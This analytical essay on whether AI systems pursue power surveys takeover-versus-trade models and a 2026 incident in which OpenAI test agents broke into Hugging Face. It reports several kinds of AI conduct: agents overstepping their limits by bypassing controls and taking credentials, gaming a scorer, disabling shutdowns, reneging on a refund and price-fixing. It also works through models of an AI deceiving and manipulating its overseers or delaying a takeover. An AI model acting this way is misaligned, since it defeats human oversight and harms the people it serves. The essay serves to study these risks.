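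Neither model can show which kind of future is more likely, because both start with civilisations that can already expand through space. The lack of visible aliens can't decide between them either, since both models can explain it. There may also be no such civilisations, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* notes is plausible given how little biologists know about the origin of life. More detailed observations could help. Hanson predicts a shortage of resources that support fast growth, and perhaps the remains of old mines and launchers. Sandberg and colleagues would look for signs that something is preventing galaxies from losing matter.

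A single government at the start could perhaps prevent the race. Bostrom's *What is a singleton?* (2006) argues that a singleton would solve certain coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. But distance makes central control much harder, so Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting superintelligent surveillance on every craft to prevent what it calls "galactic anarchy".

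If a government didn't trust such a system, it might prefer not to expand at all. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* predicts a struggle between a strong world government that blocks expansion and rebels who try to slip past it. Each colony the government allowed would add to what its people owned, but could also become the kind of rival it had avoided at home.

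## An AI choosing between takeover and trade with humans

A world government that lets colonies grow gains both partners and possible rivals. An advanced AI would face a similar choice about humans. People run the power stations and chip factories it depends on, but they can also switch it off or build a competitor. If its goals differ from theirs, their usefulness might be a reason to trade with them and leave them in charge of their own affairs, or only to keep them working until machines can do their jobs.

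### What has to be in place first

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith sets out three groups of conditions for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended.

The first group concerns agency. The AI must be able to make plans, choose between them and stick to the one it chose, and it must consider plans that involve seizing power. The ability to plan isn't enough, because a language model can write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words by weighing their consequences.

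The second group concerns motivation. The AI must care about some outcome in the world, and its horizon must be long enough for it to gain power and then use it. An AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task has no time to break into extra computers, even if they would help. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AIs with unlimited horizons, but some jobs need fairly long ones, such as helping a company grow over five years. Training could also produce a longer horizon than the developers wanted.

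The third group concerns incentives. Going rogue must look better to the AI than its best alternative. Whether it does depends on how satisfied the AI is with that alternative, how much it wants what power would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get power, and how much it dislikes failing. Carlsmith describes an employee who has an even chance of succeeding if she tries to steal $10 million from her company. She has to weigh the money against her present job, the lying, a life on the run and the risk that the police catch her.

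Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet the conditions on agency and motivation, or come close, because useful assistants need most of the same abilities. He is less sure about incentives. Like Thorstad, he thinks an AI wouldn't necessarily try to take over just because power would be useful to it.

### Trade at 1, control at 10

Suppose a misaligned AI can trade with people for a payoff of 1 a year for ever. If it attempts a takeover and succeeds, it gets 10 a year. If it fails, people switch it off and it gets nothing. An AI that values every unit equally should make the attempt if its chance of success is above 10 per cent.

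Other AIs need a higher chance of success before takeover is the better choice. If value grows with the square root of the payoff, control is worth only about 3.2 times as much as trade, and the threshold rises to 32 per cent. An AI that can get nearly everything it wants through trade might value full control only 1.2 times as much as trade, which raises the threshold to 83 per cent.

| How the AI values full control | Chance of success above which takeover pays | Yearly trade payoff that would deter a takeover with a 90% chance |
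|---|---|---|
| 10 (every unit counts equally) | 10% | more than 9 |
| 3.2 (square root) | 32% | more than 8.1 |
| 1.2 (nearly satisfied by trade) | 83% | more than 1.08 |

The last column shows how much people would have to offer an AI that was already likely to win. A slightly better deal would satisfy the third AI, but the other two would want most of what they could get by force. The second AI is much more cautious than the first when the odds of winning are poor, but it would want almost as much as the first when the odds are good.

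A harsher penalty for failure also deters takeover attempts. If the first AI lost 10 a year after failing, instead of being left with nothing, its threshold would rise from 10 to 55 per cent. But Carlsmith is very wary of punishing AIs, for both ethical and practical reasons. He would rather combine several milder measures, such as making takeover harder, making cooperation more rewarding, and training AIs to dislike deception. Societies prevent theft in much the same way, with locks and police, and by teaching children that stealing is wrong.

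### A better chance next year

These thresholds assume that the AI must act now or never. Suppose instead that its chance of success is 20 per cent today and will be 90 per cent in a year, as it gains experience and access to more machines. It values every unit equally and has a yearly discount factor γ of 0.95, so one unit a year for ever is worth 20 units today.

| Plan | Calculation | Value today |
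|---|---|---|
| Never attempt a takeover | 1 × 20 | 20 |
| Attempt it now | 0.2 × 10 × 20 | 40 |
| Trade for a year, then attempt it | 1 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 × 20 | 172 |

The AI therefore trades peacefully this year and attempts a takeover next year. It would do the same if its chance of success today were only 5 per cent, which is below the threshold. So its good behaviour this year is no evidence that its pursuit of power has lapsed.

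In this example, any AI with γ above 1/8 prefers to wait a year rather than act at once. A more patient AI may wait much longer. Once its chance of a successful takeover has reached 90 per cent, an AI with γ = 0.95 would wait another year only if that raised its chance above 94 per cent. With γ = 0.999, it would wait for an improvement of less than a tenth of a percentage point. A far-sighted AI could therefore trade for a long time, until its chance stopped improving. This would benefit people and give them longer to discover what it wanted.

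If the AI dislikes the lies and break-ins a takeover requires, that dislike can be counted as a single penalty at the time of the attempt. A penalty of 20 is enough to make attempting now no better than never attempting. For an attempt a year from now, the penalty would have to be 160.

According to Carlsmith, this is why the classic arguments for AI takeover are simplest when an AI can win very easily and by many routes. Such an AI hardly has to worry about failure, and it can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. Even a slight preference for control over the best available deal is then enough for it to choose takeover. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI will be this strong, particularly if AI improves very fast, but other AIs nearly as capable may hold it back.

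Those AIs might join it instead, but then they would have to share the gains. If three AIs split the 10 equally, each gets about 3.3, and the threshold for the first kind of AI rises from 10 to 30 per cent. Carlsmith also points out that the same AIs could have made a deal that included people.

### The risk that people switch it off

An AI might want control only for its own safety. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studies an AI that receives the same reward r at every step whether or not people are in charge. While they are, they switch it off with probability p at each step. It can remove this risk for good by taking over, which costs it C and the reward for that step. The two options are worth

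staying under control: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

taking over: γr / (1 − γ) − C.

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 1 per cent, staying is worth about 50 and taking over is worth 99 − C, so the AI takes over if C is less than about 49 steps' reward. With γ = 0.9 and p = 10 per cent, that limit falls below 4. An AI with γ = 0.5 wouldn't take over even if C were zero and people had a 50 per cent chance of switching it off at every step.

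Patience makes takeover more attractive here, whereas in the earlier example it made the AI wait. Here the AI has nothing to wait for, because Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds and never gets easier. He acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if waiting improved the AI's odds of success.

Because control brings this AI no extra reward, it would lose by taking over if it were certain that nobody would ever switch it off. If γ is 0.99 and takeover forfeits 10 steps' reward, people could remove the AI's incentive to take over by reducing p to about 1 in 800. But they would then hardly ever use the off switch, even when they had good reason to. Promising to use it so rarely would also do little to restrain an AI that could get ten times as much by ruling as by trading.

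Saklakov then lets people respond. If they can see that the AI would gain by taking over, they have reason to switch it off first. An AI that expects this faces a higher p and has more reason to act. He concludes that peace can be stable only if the AI would be worse off fighting. The AI may therefore provoke resistance, but in his model an AI that moves first meets none.

### Contracts as a way out

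The law might change what each side gains from peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that, under present law, humans and AIs will probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Each side's best strategy would be to destroy the other or permanently disempower it.

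Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the other gets 0. Attacking gets the AI 4 instead of 3 if people stay peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if they attack, so it attacks whichever it expects. The same reasoning leads people to attack.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* adds that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one the law gives some animals, would have little effect. The economic rights would let humans and AIs make many small deals over a long period. Neither side would have to risk much on any one deal, and both would lose future deals if they went to war.

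Suppose trade adds t to each side's payoff, but only if neither attacks. Once t is above 1, a side that expects peace does better by keeping it, since 3 + t is more than 4. But a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting, so war remains possible. Trade has turned the dilemma into a problem of trust, and the more each side gains from trade, the greater the risk of attack it can accept. If t is 1.1, the AI keeps the peace only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 9 per cent. If t is 2, it can accept a chance of up to 50 per cent, and if t is 5, up to 80 per cent.

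The argument that an AI would prefer trade to takeover assumes that an attack would end trade. An AI that could seize the factories and force people to keep working in them might keep most of the benefit of trade. That benefit would also shrink as machines became able to do the work people had been selling. Courts can enforce a contract only against a party that can't defy them. An AI that owned property could save its earnings and buy computers and robots that would raise its chance of takeover from 20 to 90 per cent.

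Rights therefore look most useful while people still have something to sell and neither side is sure of winning. They could make that period safer, but it is hard to say by how much. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a follow-up post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found almost no other formal game theory about humans and AGIs.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Nature seems to offer a more hopeful precedent, because powerful species leave most weaker ones alone and sometimes cooperate with them. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young, although the wolves could easily eat them. They probably cooperate because the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. People could do great harm to bees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops.

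Some agents avoid each other instead of fighting. A diver who meets a jellyfish usually swims away rather than trying to exterminate jellyfish. Large companies and criminal gangs often find it cheaper to look for new customers than to destroy a competitor, partly because a desperate opponent can do a lot of damage. Most species ignore each other, as people ignore most plankton.

Greater ability makes cooperation and avoidance easier, as well as destruction. People don't hire ants to inspect narrow pipes, for example, mainly because they can't explain the job to the ants, but an AI could explain a job to a human. On this view, although an AI would be much more capable than any animal, its ability alone gives no reason to expect more extermination than in the past.

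That conclusion holds only if greater ability reduces the resources needed for every option by similar proportions. Suppose avoiding a rival takes 5 units of resources and eliminating it takes 50. If a new technology reduces these to 4 and 3, eliminating the rival takes less than avoiding it. Indifference doesn't guarantee safety either. People clearing land for farms have wiped out rainforest species they had never noticed.

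Bees also can't switch people off or build something that could replace people as the dominant species, whereas humans may be able to do both to an AI. And people keep useful bees in hives, breed them and take their honey. The precedent suggests that a useful species may survive, but not that it keeps control over its own life.

### Who replaces a broken chip?

A more specific reason to spare humans is that an AI can't yet maintain itself. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, criticises Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of an agent that takes resources wherever they are useful. The model assumes that the agent knows everything about its world and that its resources never wear out. A real AI would depend on processors, cables, cooling pumps and power stations, all of which break down, and on a world economy that it could not fully observe. It might take something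 that seemed unneeded and so destroy part of what kept it running.

Neyer concludes that the safest course for the AI may be to support the people and other complex agents around it. Copying itself elsewhere is not an easy solution, because a copy could develop faults and become a competitor. People, however, repair themselves, run on about 90 watts, and can do anything from unplugging a cable to debugging a neural network. When Neyer worked on data-centre reliability at Google, getting a robot to plug in optical cables reliably proved very hard.

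An AI that took over too early and lost these people would be a clear example of depletion, but takeover is a bad choice only if the risk of breakdown is large. Suppose an AI could certainly take over and would then get 10 a year, but without human help it would have some chance each year of breaking down for good. With γ = 0.95, trade at 1 a year is better only if that chance is above about 47 per cent. The chance would easily exceed this for an AI that needed people to keep the electricity on, but might not for one with a few competent repair robots.

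Commenting on Neyer's essay, Richard Ngo said that this was a good argument against suddenly killing humans but not against gradually replacing them with automation. Human labour is cheap now but won't always be the cheapest option, and automation also leaves people with less say over the future. Ngo added that rulers who needed cheap labour have often enslaved people instead of treating them well. An AI that needs human workers may therefore have reason both to keep them alive and to seek power over them.

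Another commenter, Donald Hobson, expected AI's dependence on humans to end quickly. He suggested that an AI could pose as a human chief executive who works remotely, found a robotics company, and set up self-replicating robots in a remote place. The plan could work even if the robots took ten times as long as people on every task, provided they were reliable and nobody found them. Hobson also thought it contradictory for an AI to trust humans, whose goals differ from its own, but fear an exact copy of itself.

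Hobson and Ngo both assume that machines will eventually be able to do everything an AI needs, including mining and chip-making, and that people won't prevent it. Hobson also assumes that the AI can reach this point before anyone notices, which is much harder than designing one good robot. Another commenter observed that an AI that tried to run a chip industry with a slightly mistaken plan could damage the economy it still relied on.

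Neyer accepted that the AI would want to keep people alive only until it could replace them, and suggested watching for signs that it was close to doing so. One sign would be a sealed data centre that repaired itself and needed only discarded electronics from outside.

*Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* extends the argument from dependence to an AI that wants only to learn and grow. This AI would rely on people for electricity, parts and new ideas, so it would protect them from nuclear war and engineered viruses. But it might do this through methods such as manipulation, coercion, sabotage and hacking, which would give it a great deal of power over them. One reader replied that once such an AI no longer needed humans, it might put them into terrible situations just because those situations were new to it.

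### Leaving Earth instead

An AI might reduce its dependence on humans by moving off Earth. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) argues that writers on AI takeover tend to treat Earth as the only place worth controlling. Machines don't need air or mild weather, and space contains far more energy and material. An AI could cooperate with people while it built factories and computers on Mars, for example, where it would probably find carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and metals. It would import precision parts from Earth at first and later make them itself. Potapov thinks this could take from a few decades to a century.

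In the early years, a war would cut off the parts the AI needed. As its factories grew, it would have less to fear from an off switch on Earth. Potapov gives no numbers for this argument, but Saklakov's formula can illustrate it. With γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent yearly risk of shutdown, the AI takes over if doing so would lose it less than about 49 years' reward. If moving away from Earth ends the risk after 50 years, that threshold falls to about 31, and if the move takes 20 years, to about 16. Being able to leave sooner therefore makes war less attractive, even to a very patient AI.

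The AI might still attack later, when it no longer needs anything from Earth. Potapov argues that it would have much less reason to by then, because people would no longer control it or stand between it and the resources it wants. He says its long-term treatment of people would still depend on its goals, and he doesn't claim that independence would make it benevolent.

His reply works well for an AI that mainly wants security, but less well for one that wants as many resources as possible, since it could use Earth's too. Such an AI might leave Earth until last if other places were easier to exploit, but this would only be a delay, like the one in the takeover calculation.

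People could also build another AI after the first one left. The instrumental convergence page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligent AI would want to prevent this, because a rival might destroy it or take a share of the universe's resources. The AI doesn't control when people might succeed, so it faces a deadline and may act before it is ready. The page adds that a week-long plan has fewer chances to go wrong than a century-long one. If people had a 1 per cent chance each year of building a dangerous rival, an AI that took 50 years to move to Mars would face a 39 per cent chance that they would build one before it finished.

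A deadline matters most to an AI whose position is improving slowly. In the earlier example, where its chance of takeover rises from 20 to 90 per cent in a year, it should wait unless the chance that a rival destroys it in the meantime is above 77 per cent. If its chance of takeover would rise only to 25 per cent, that threshold falls to about 18 per cent. An attempt made now would fail four times out of five, so the threat of a rival may lead AIs in this position to try early and leave most of them with nothing.

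This objection assumes that the new AI would be a serious threat and that the first one could not stop it without controlling people. An enforceable ban on building more such systems, with inspections both sides trusted, could remove the deadline at much less risk. People would have to give up the freedom to build a replacement, and that freedom is a form of power over the first AI.

### The cost of a human override

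Even if people never built a rival, their ability to stop an AI or change its goal could still be a disadvantage to it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that this holds for a wide range of goals, because an AI with an unfinished goal expects to achieve less of it if people may intervene. Clark compares four responses: accepting the risk, becoming indispensable, influencing people so that they are less likely to intervene, and removing people or their ability to intervene.

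Suppose an AI could achieve 100 units of its goal if nobody interfered, but there is a 10 per cent chance that people will override it and reduce that total by 80. Its expected total is therefore 92 units. It would also lose 20 units if people were no longer there to supply electricity, parts and other help. Removing them would prevent an override but leave it with 80 units, so it shouldn't do so even if the attempt took no resources and was certain to succeed.

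If machines reduced this loss to 2, successful removal would leave the AI with 98. A failed attempt might leave it with nothing, so it would need a chance of success above 94 per cent. People can raise this threshold only a little by threatening a harsher response, because the AI already expects to lose everything if it fails. They would do better to make success less likely. Clark also points out that a comparison of single decisions leaves out the possibility that the AI could spend years weakening human defences before it acted.

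An AI may gain from influencing people much earlier. Suppose a campaign to make people less watchful uses up 0.5 and has an even chance of halving the risk of an override, a reduction worth 4. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that people discover it and leave the AI with only 10. On average the AI gains about 0.7, even while it still depends on people for 20. Their usefulness protects them from removal but not from manipulation. Clark notes that employees and companies behave similarly. They almost never overthrow the people they answer to, but they lobby them, withhold information and try to become too important to replace.

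An AI that cared about human welfare might also choose takeover. Clark guesses that about 20,000 people work at the leading AI laboratories and their regulators, or one person in 400,000 worldwide. If the AI's goal is to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, the harm from manipulating these people would hardly affect the total. Manipulating them would count for much more if the goal included the loss of human control as a harm to everyone.

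All this assumes that the AI sees an override purely as a loss. Clark calls such an AI "settled" and accepts that researchers disagree about how common settled AIs will be. An AI that expects people to catch some of its mistakes has a reason to let them interfere. If it lost 8 on average from overrides but would have lost 12 from the errors they prevented, it would be better off by 4 with people controlling the off switch. The AI has this reason only as long as people can find mistakes that it would miss.

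## AI agents in the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and in laboratory tests

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the hosting company Hugging Face. Unlike the agents in the thought experiments, they left a record of their actions and of much of their written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model similar in scale to the company's public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

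OpenAI let outside researchers study the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### A prize they already had

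The agents' task came from ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The instructions warned that an agent that got in any other way would fail. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which means many agents had an impossible task.

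OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents from 7 July, intending each to work alone. Some had budgets large enough to run for days. About 1,200 of them, many with impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for one another, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so any agent could have submitted one that night and received full marks. But the agents had read ExploitGym's published paper and concluded that the scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent the next few days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. This search led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs and learn from them how the scorer worked.

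An agent's reason to seek power ends when it believes it has finished its task. Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps recounting a million clips because it can't be quite sure that it has finished. The ExploitGym agents had much greater doubt because they expected to fail, so they went on gathering access for days after they had what they needed.

At least one agent decided that its existing answer was good enough and dropped its plan to tamper with the scoring. It wrote that the answer was more than 90 per cent likely to pass, while tampering would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20 per cent.

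### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

An agent found working credentials for Hugging Face on 10 July. The next day, other agents ran their own programs on the company's servers, and by early 12 July they had reached private database records and code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined.

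Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and list the reasons each one gave, and most agents gave several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
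| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or earlier runs for about 30. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

The closest match to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted is the 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials in general. OpenAI had asked each of them for one flag, and the task didn't mention servers or passwords. Often an agent joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help, hoping to find something useful. The first agent to run its own programs on Hugging Face's servers wrote that even the records of failed runs "could have novel exploration".

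The counts are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the transcripts, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators had no time to check its labels in detail. Elsewhere they found it adopting the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case playing down plainly deceptive behaviour. An agent's message on joining may also leave out some of what led it to join.

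The agents knew they were acting outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. In Carlsmith's terms, these agents had some dislike of the means, but for nearly all of them even a vague hope of learning something outweighed it.

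### Ending a run to help the others

Self-preservation is the first item on Bostrom's list, yet some of these agents gave up their own runs. Recruiter agents sought volunteers, usually ones with little budget left, for experiments that could crash the volunteer or ruin its task. One volunteer promised to report back after trying something that might shut it down permanently, but it never did. After about ten minutes, the others began warning one another not to repeat the test.

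Another agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget. It also believed it had already spoiled its chances, because it had seen the flag too early and thought the scorer would notice. After some pressure from the others, it agreed, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

This fits the view that an agent values its survival as a means, so it has little reason to protect its survival once continuing can no longer help with the task. But that explains only why the agent was willing to stop, not why it would stop for the sake of others. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of passing, and its sacrifice would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The agent would give up 0.01 expected passes, and the others would gain 3. An agent that counts only its own score would still refuse unless it got something in return.

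These agents often seem to have valued the others' success as well as their own. The one that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer later directed hundreds of agents. Salib expects an AI to hesitate to strengthen a successor, even one with the same kind of goal, if each wants the success for itself. Each of these agents had its own score, yet the investigators noticed no free-riding, and the agents rarely made explicit trades. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. If that training explains the cooperation, agents trained differently may not cooperate.

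The group also developed rules about who controlled what. Agents claimed ownership of shared files, asked others to hold off and vetoed plans. When the owner of one important file went silent, a teammate debated whether to break the rule that only the owner could write to it. The teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and replaced the missing file. The owner later came back and thanked it. The rules could also be a formality, as when another agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. None of this looks like a struggle for dominance within the group, and the agents were hardly rivals, since one agent passing didn't prevent another from passing.

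### How the attack stopped

Most of the attackers don't seem to have stopped by choice. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but don't know what it was or whether the agents would otherwise have got the passing score they were after.

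Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. One of them mistook the failure for an overloaded server and decided to wait. By then the agents on the board were looking for access elsewhere and had turned back to the OpenAI system that supplied them with software. They obtained administrator credentials for it that day.

The case closest to lapse involves the newcomer that had taken over the first agent's projects. It sent agents to check whether Hugging Face's network was connected to the impossible targets, hoping the group could swap those targets for easier ones. They found no connection, and the newcomer seems to have lost interest while the servers were still open. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

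### Whether the agents brought resistance on themselves

OpenAI first responded before the attack. Agents in earlier tests had gained administrator access to the same OpenAI system on 26 June and were already leaving messages there. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and replaced the system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It let the tests resume on 7 July, and by the next evening new agents had found one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

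OpenAI was slow to connect the attack with its own tests. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company asked Hugging Face after an internal investigation to revoke the credentials its agents had been using, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

To count as provoked resistance, a response must leave the agent worse off than if it had held back. Whether that happened here depends on what counts as the agent.

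A single run lost little by attacking Hugging Face. When Hugging Face locked it out, it lost only access it had gained through the attack, and if its task was impossible, following the rules would have earned it nothing either. The research model as a whole lost more. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated it, encrypted it and blocked even its own researchers from accessing it. OpenAI would presumably have kept using the model if its agents had kept to their tasks, so seeking access probably left the model worse off. The example is imperfect, because OpenAI had never intended to release the model and might have retired it soon anyway.

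An agent can provoke resistance without foreseeing it, as a shopkeeper can drive customers away by repeatedly raising prices. But resistance can deter an agent only if the agent foresees it and cares about it, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that these agents were weighing what people might do to the model in August. Many of them wanted to alter the records of their own runs, but in every case the investigators saw, the stated reason was to fool the automated scorer and had nothing to do with people. The later agents couldn't have learned much from the pause in early July, because the messages in which earlier agents might have recorded it were gone.

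OpenAI's response to the intrusion may change how later models behave, but the cause of any change will be hard to identify. The plan in its technical report of August 2026 includes tighter network protection, monitoring of the agents' reasoning, and changes to both the early and late stages of training. If later models seek less access, the reason could be fewer opportunities, the expectation of being caught, or a change in their goals, and only a change in goals would mean that their pursuit of power had weakened.

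### Christiano's reading and a milder one

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, discussed the incident in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. The podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, republished the lectures. According to its introduction, Christiano thinks the episode followed "almost the same arc" as an attempted AI takeover, but the agents didn't escalate to seeing humans as obstacles or aiming for a full takeover.

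Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems decide what happens on Earth and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The July agents were nowhere near that, since a company with a security team shut them out by cancelling their access. In October he described the harm from such incidents as "very small-scale", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, but added that far more capable systems, trained on a broader range of tasks, might do irreversible harm in the same way.

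People who investigated the damage at Hugging Face took a milder view. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, fairly cautiously. OpenAI likewise maintained that its models had acted only to solve the test problem. On this reading, the agents were stubbornly trying to pass a test, and the remedy is to isolate the test environment properly and leave out impossible tasks.

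The milder reading is right that the agents' aim was narrow, and METR's later evidence supports this. It is less convincing where it suggests that the agents didn't realise what they were doing, since they described the attack in their own notes as outside the task. A narrow aim also isn't very reassuring, because the instrumental convergence thesis was always about agents with narrow goals, such as Russell's robot, whose only goal was to fetch coffee.

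The two readings differ most over what the same agents would have done if a person had stood in the way. Freedom Bunker's *"That's Terrifying"* (2026) quotes Christiano's warning that future agents "may end up treating humans as another obstacle" and will then look for ways to overcome it. The July agents already treated the scorer as an obstacle to study, deceive or replace. If a human examiner had been marking their work, the same reasoning might have led them to study and deceive the examiner. However, one agent that considered writing to the owner of a private dataset worried that this would manipulate a real person. It asked the group for permission first, and ethical objections stopped the idea. The investigation's agreed scope excluded whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the report cannot settle the disagreement.

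### Switching off a model in the middle of a task

The volunteers in the ExploitGym tests let their runs end when there was little left to gain from continuing. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had tested the opposite situation in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). A model had to solve a series of simple arithmetic problems on a computer. After the third problem, it received a warning that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next one. The model could change the file that contained the shutdown program.

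Even when the instructions said to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models sometimes disabled it. Codex-mini did so in 12 runs out of 100, o3 in seven and o4-mini in one. Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), also tested newer models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate of shutdown resistance reached 97 per cent in some conditions. It depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, including how clearly they asked the model to allow the shutdown and whether they suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

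Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down, and may have given the first priority. When the researchers told the models explicitly that the shutdown took priority even if problems remained unsolved, the resistance disappeared in their tests.

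This is strong evidence against an attachment to survival for its own sake, at least in the models Palisade tested. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because a model that disables a shutdown to finish its arithmetic is behaving like Russell's coffee robot. The results suggest that a clear instruction can often override that reason for resisting shutdown. The ExploitGym agents worked hard to get around a clear instruction about which flaw to use, but their task was impossible, while Palisade's models had an easy one.

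Palisade's experiment can't show whether a model would stop resisting shutdown once its task is done, because the shutdown always comes while work remains. A modified version could give the warning after the model has received the result of the last problem and has nothing left to do. A model that still disabled the shutdown would have some reason other than finishing the problems. If it no longer interfered, that would be a clear case of resistance ending with the task, though only for a task that takes a few minutes.

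### A year of selling snacks

Business simulations cover much longer periods of simulated time. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with about $2,200 on average, against about $840 for a human who played once. But every model failed badly in some runs. Some agents forgot orders or assumed that goods had arrived when they hadn't, and never recovered. One decided that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

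An agent like this stops accumulating because it has lost track of what it was doing, not because it has finished anything, met an opponent or used up its stock. An observer who saw only its bank balance could easily mistake this for lapse. The failures were not clearly connected to when the agent's working memory filled up, so a larger memory alone might not have prevented them.

Later models were much better at continuing to pursue the goal. In early 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 at the end of a simulated year in a revised version of the test, which also began with $500. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. In the competitive version, where several agents run machines in the same place and can write to one another, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

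Collusion complicates the idea that rivals wear power down, because rivals that can talk don't have to weaken each other and may gain together at someone else's expense. The agents on GovSim's lake needed agreements to keep the fish alive, whereas these sellers used one to take more from their customers. The arrangement might not last, since each seller can win customers by quietly undercutting the rest. Adding a simulated regulator that could fine or close a business would show whether an agent avoids colluding when it is risky, and whether it starts again when the regulator is gone.

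The vending machine test has a serious flaw as evidence about instrumental convergence, though. The agent is instructed to end with as much money as possible, so money is its assigned goal, and it would be surprising if it stopped accumulating it. A better test would give the agent a modest goal that money helps with, such as keeping one office supplied with drinks for a year, and leave it free to earn far more than it needs. If it kept expanding the business after stocking the full year's supply, it would be accumulating money that no longer served its goal.

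### What a test of lasting power-seeking would need

The July intrusion involved real servers but lasted only a few days, and most of the agents in it ended before they reached their goal. To find out whether power-seeking lasts, researchers would have to keep agents running after they reach their goal. They could give one group a task it can finish, truthfully tell those agents that they have passed, and keep them running with the same opportunities as before. A comparison group would still have its task to finish. Suppose 66 out of 100 unfinished agents collected credentials for general use. If only five out of 100 finished agents did so when it was just as easy, most of the motive would have lapsed. If 60 did, most of it would have remained, whatever reasons the agents gave.

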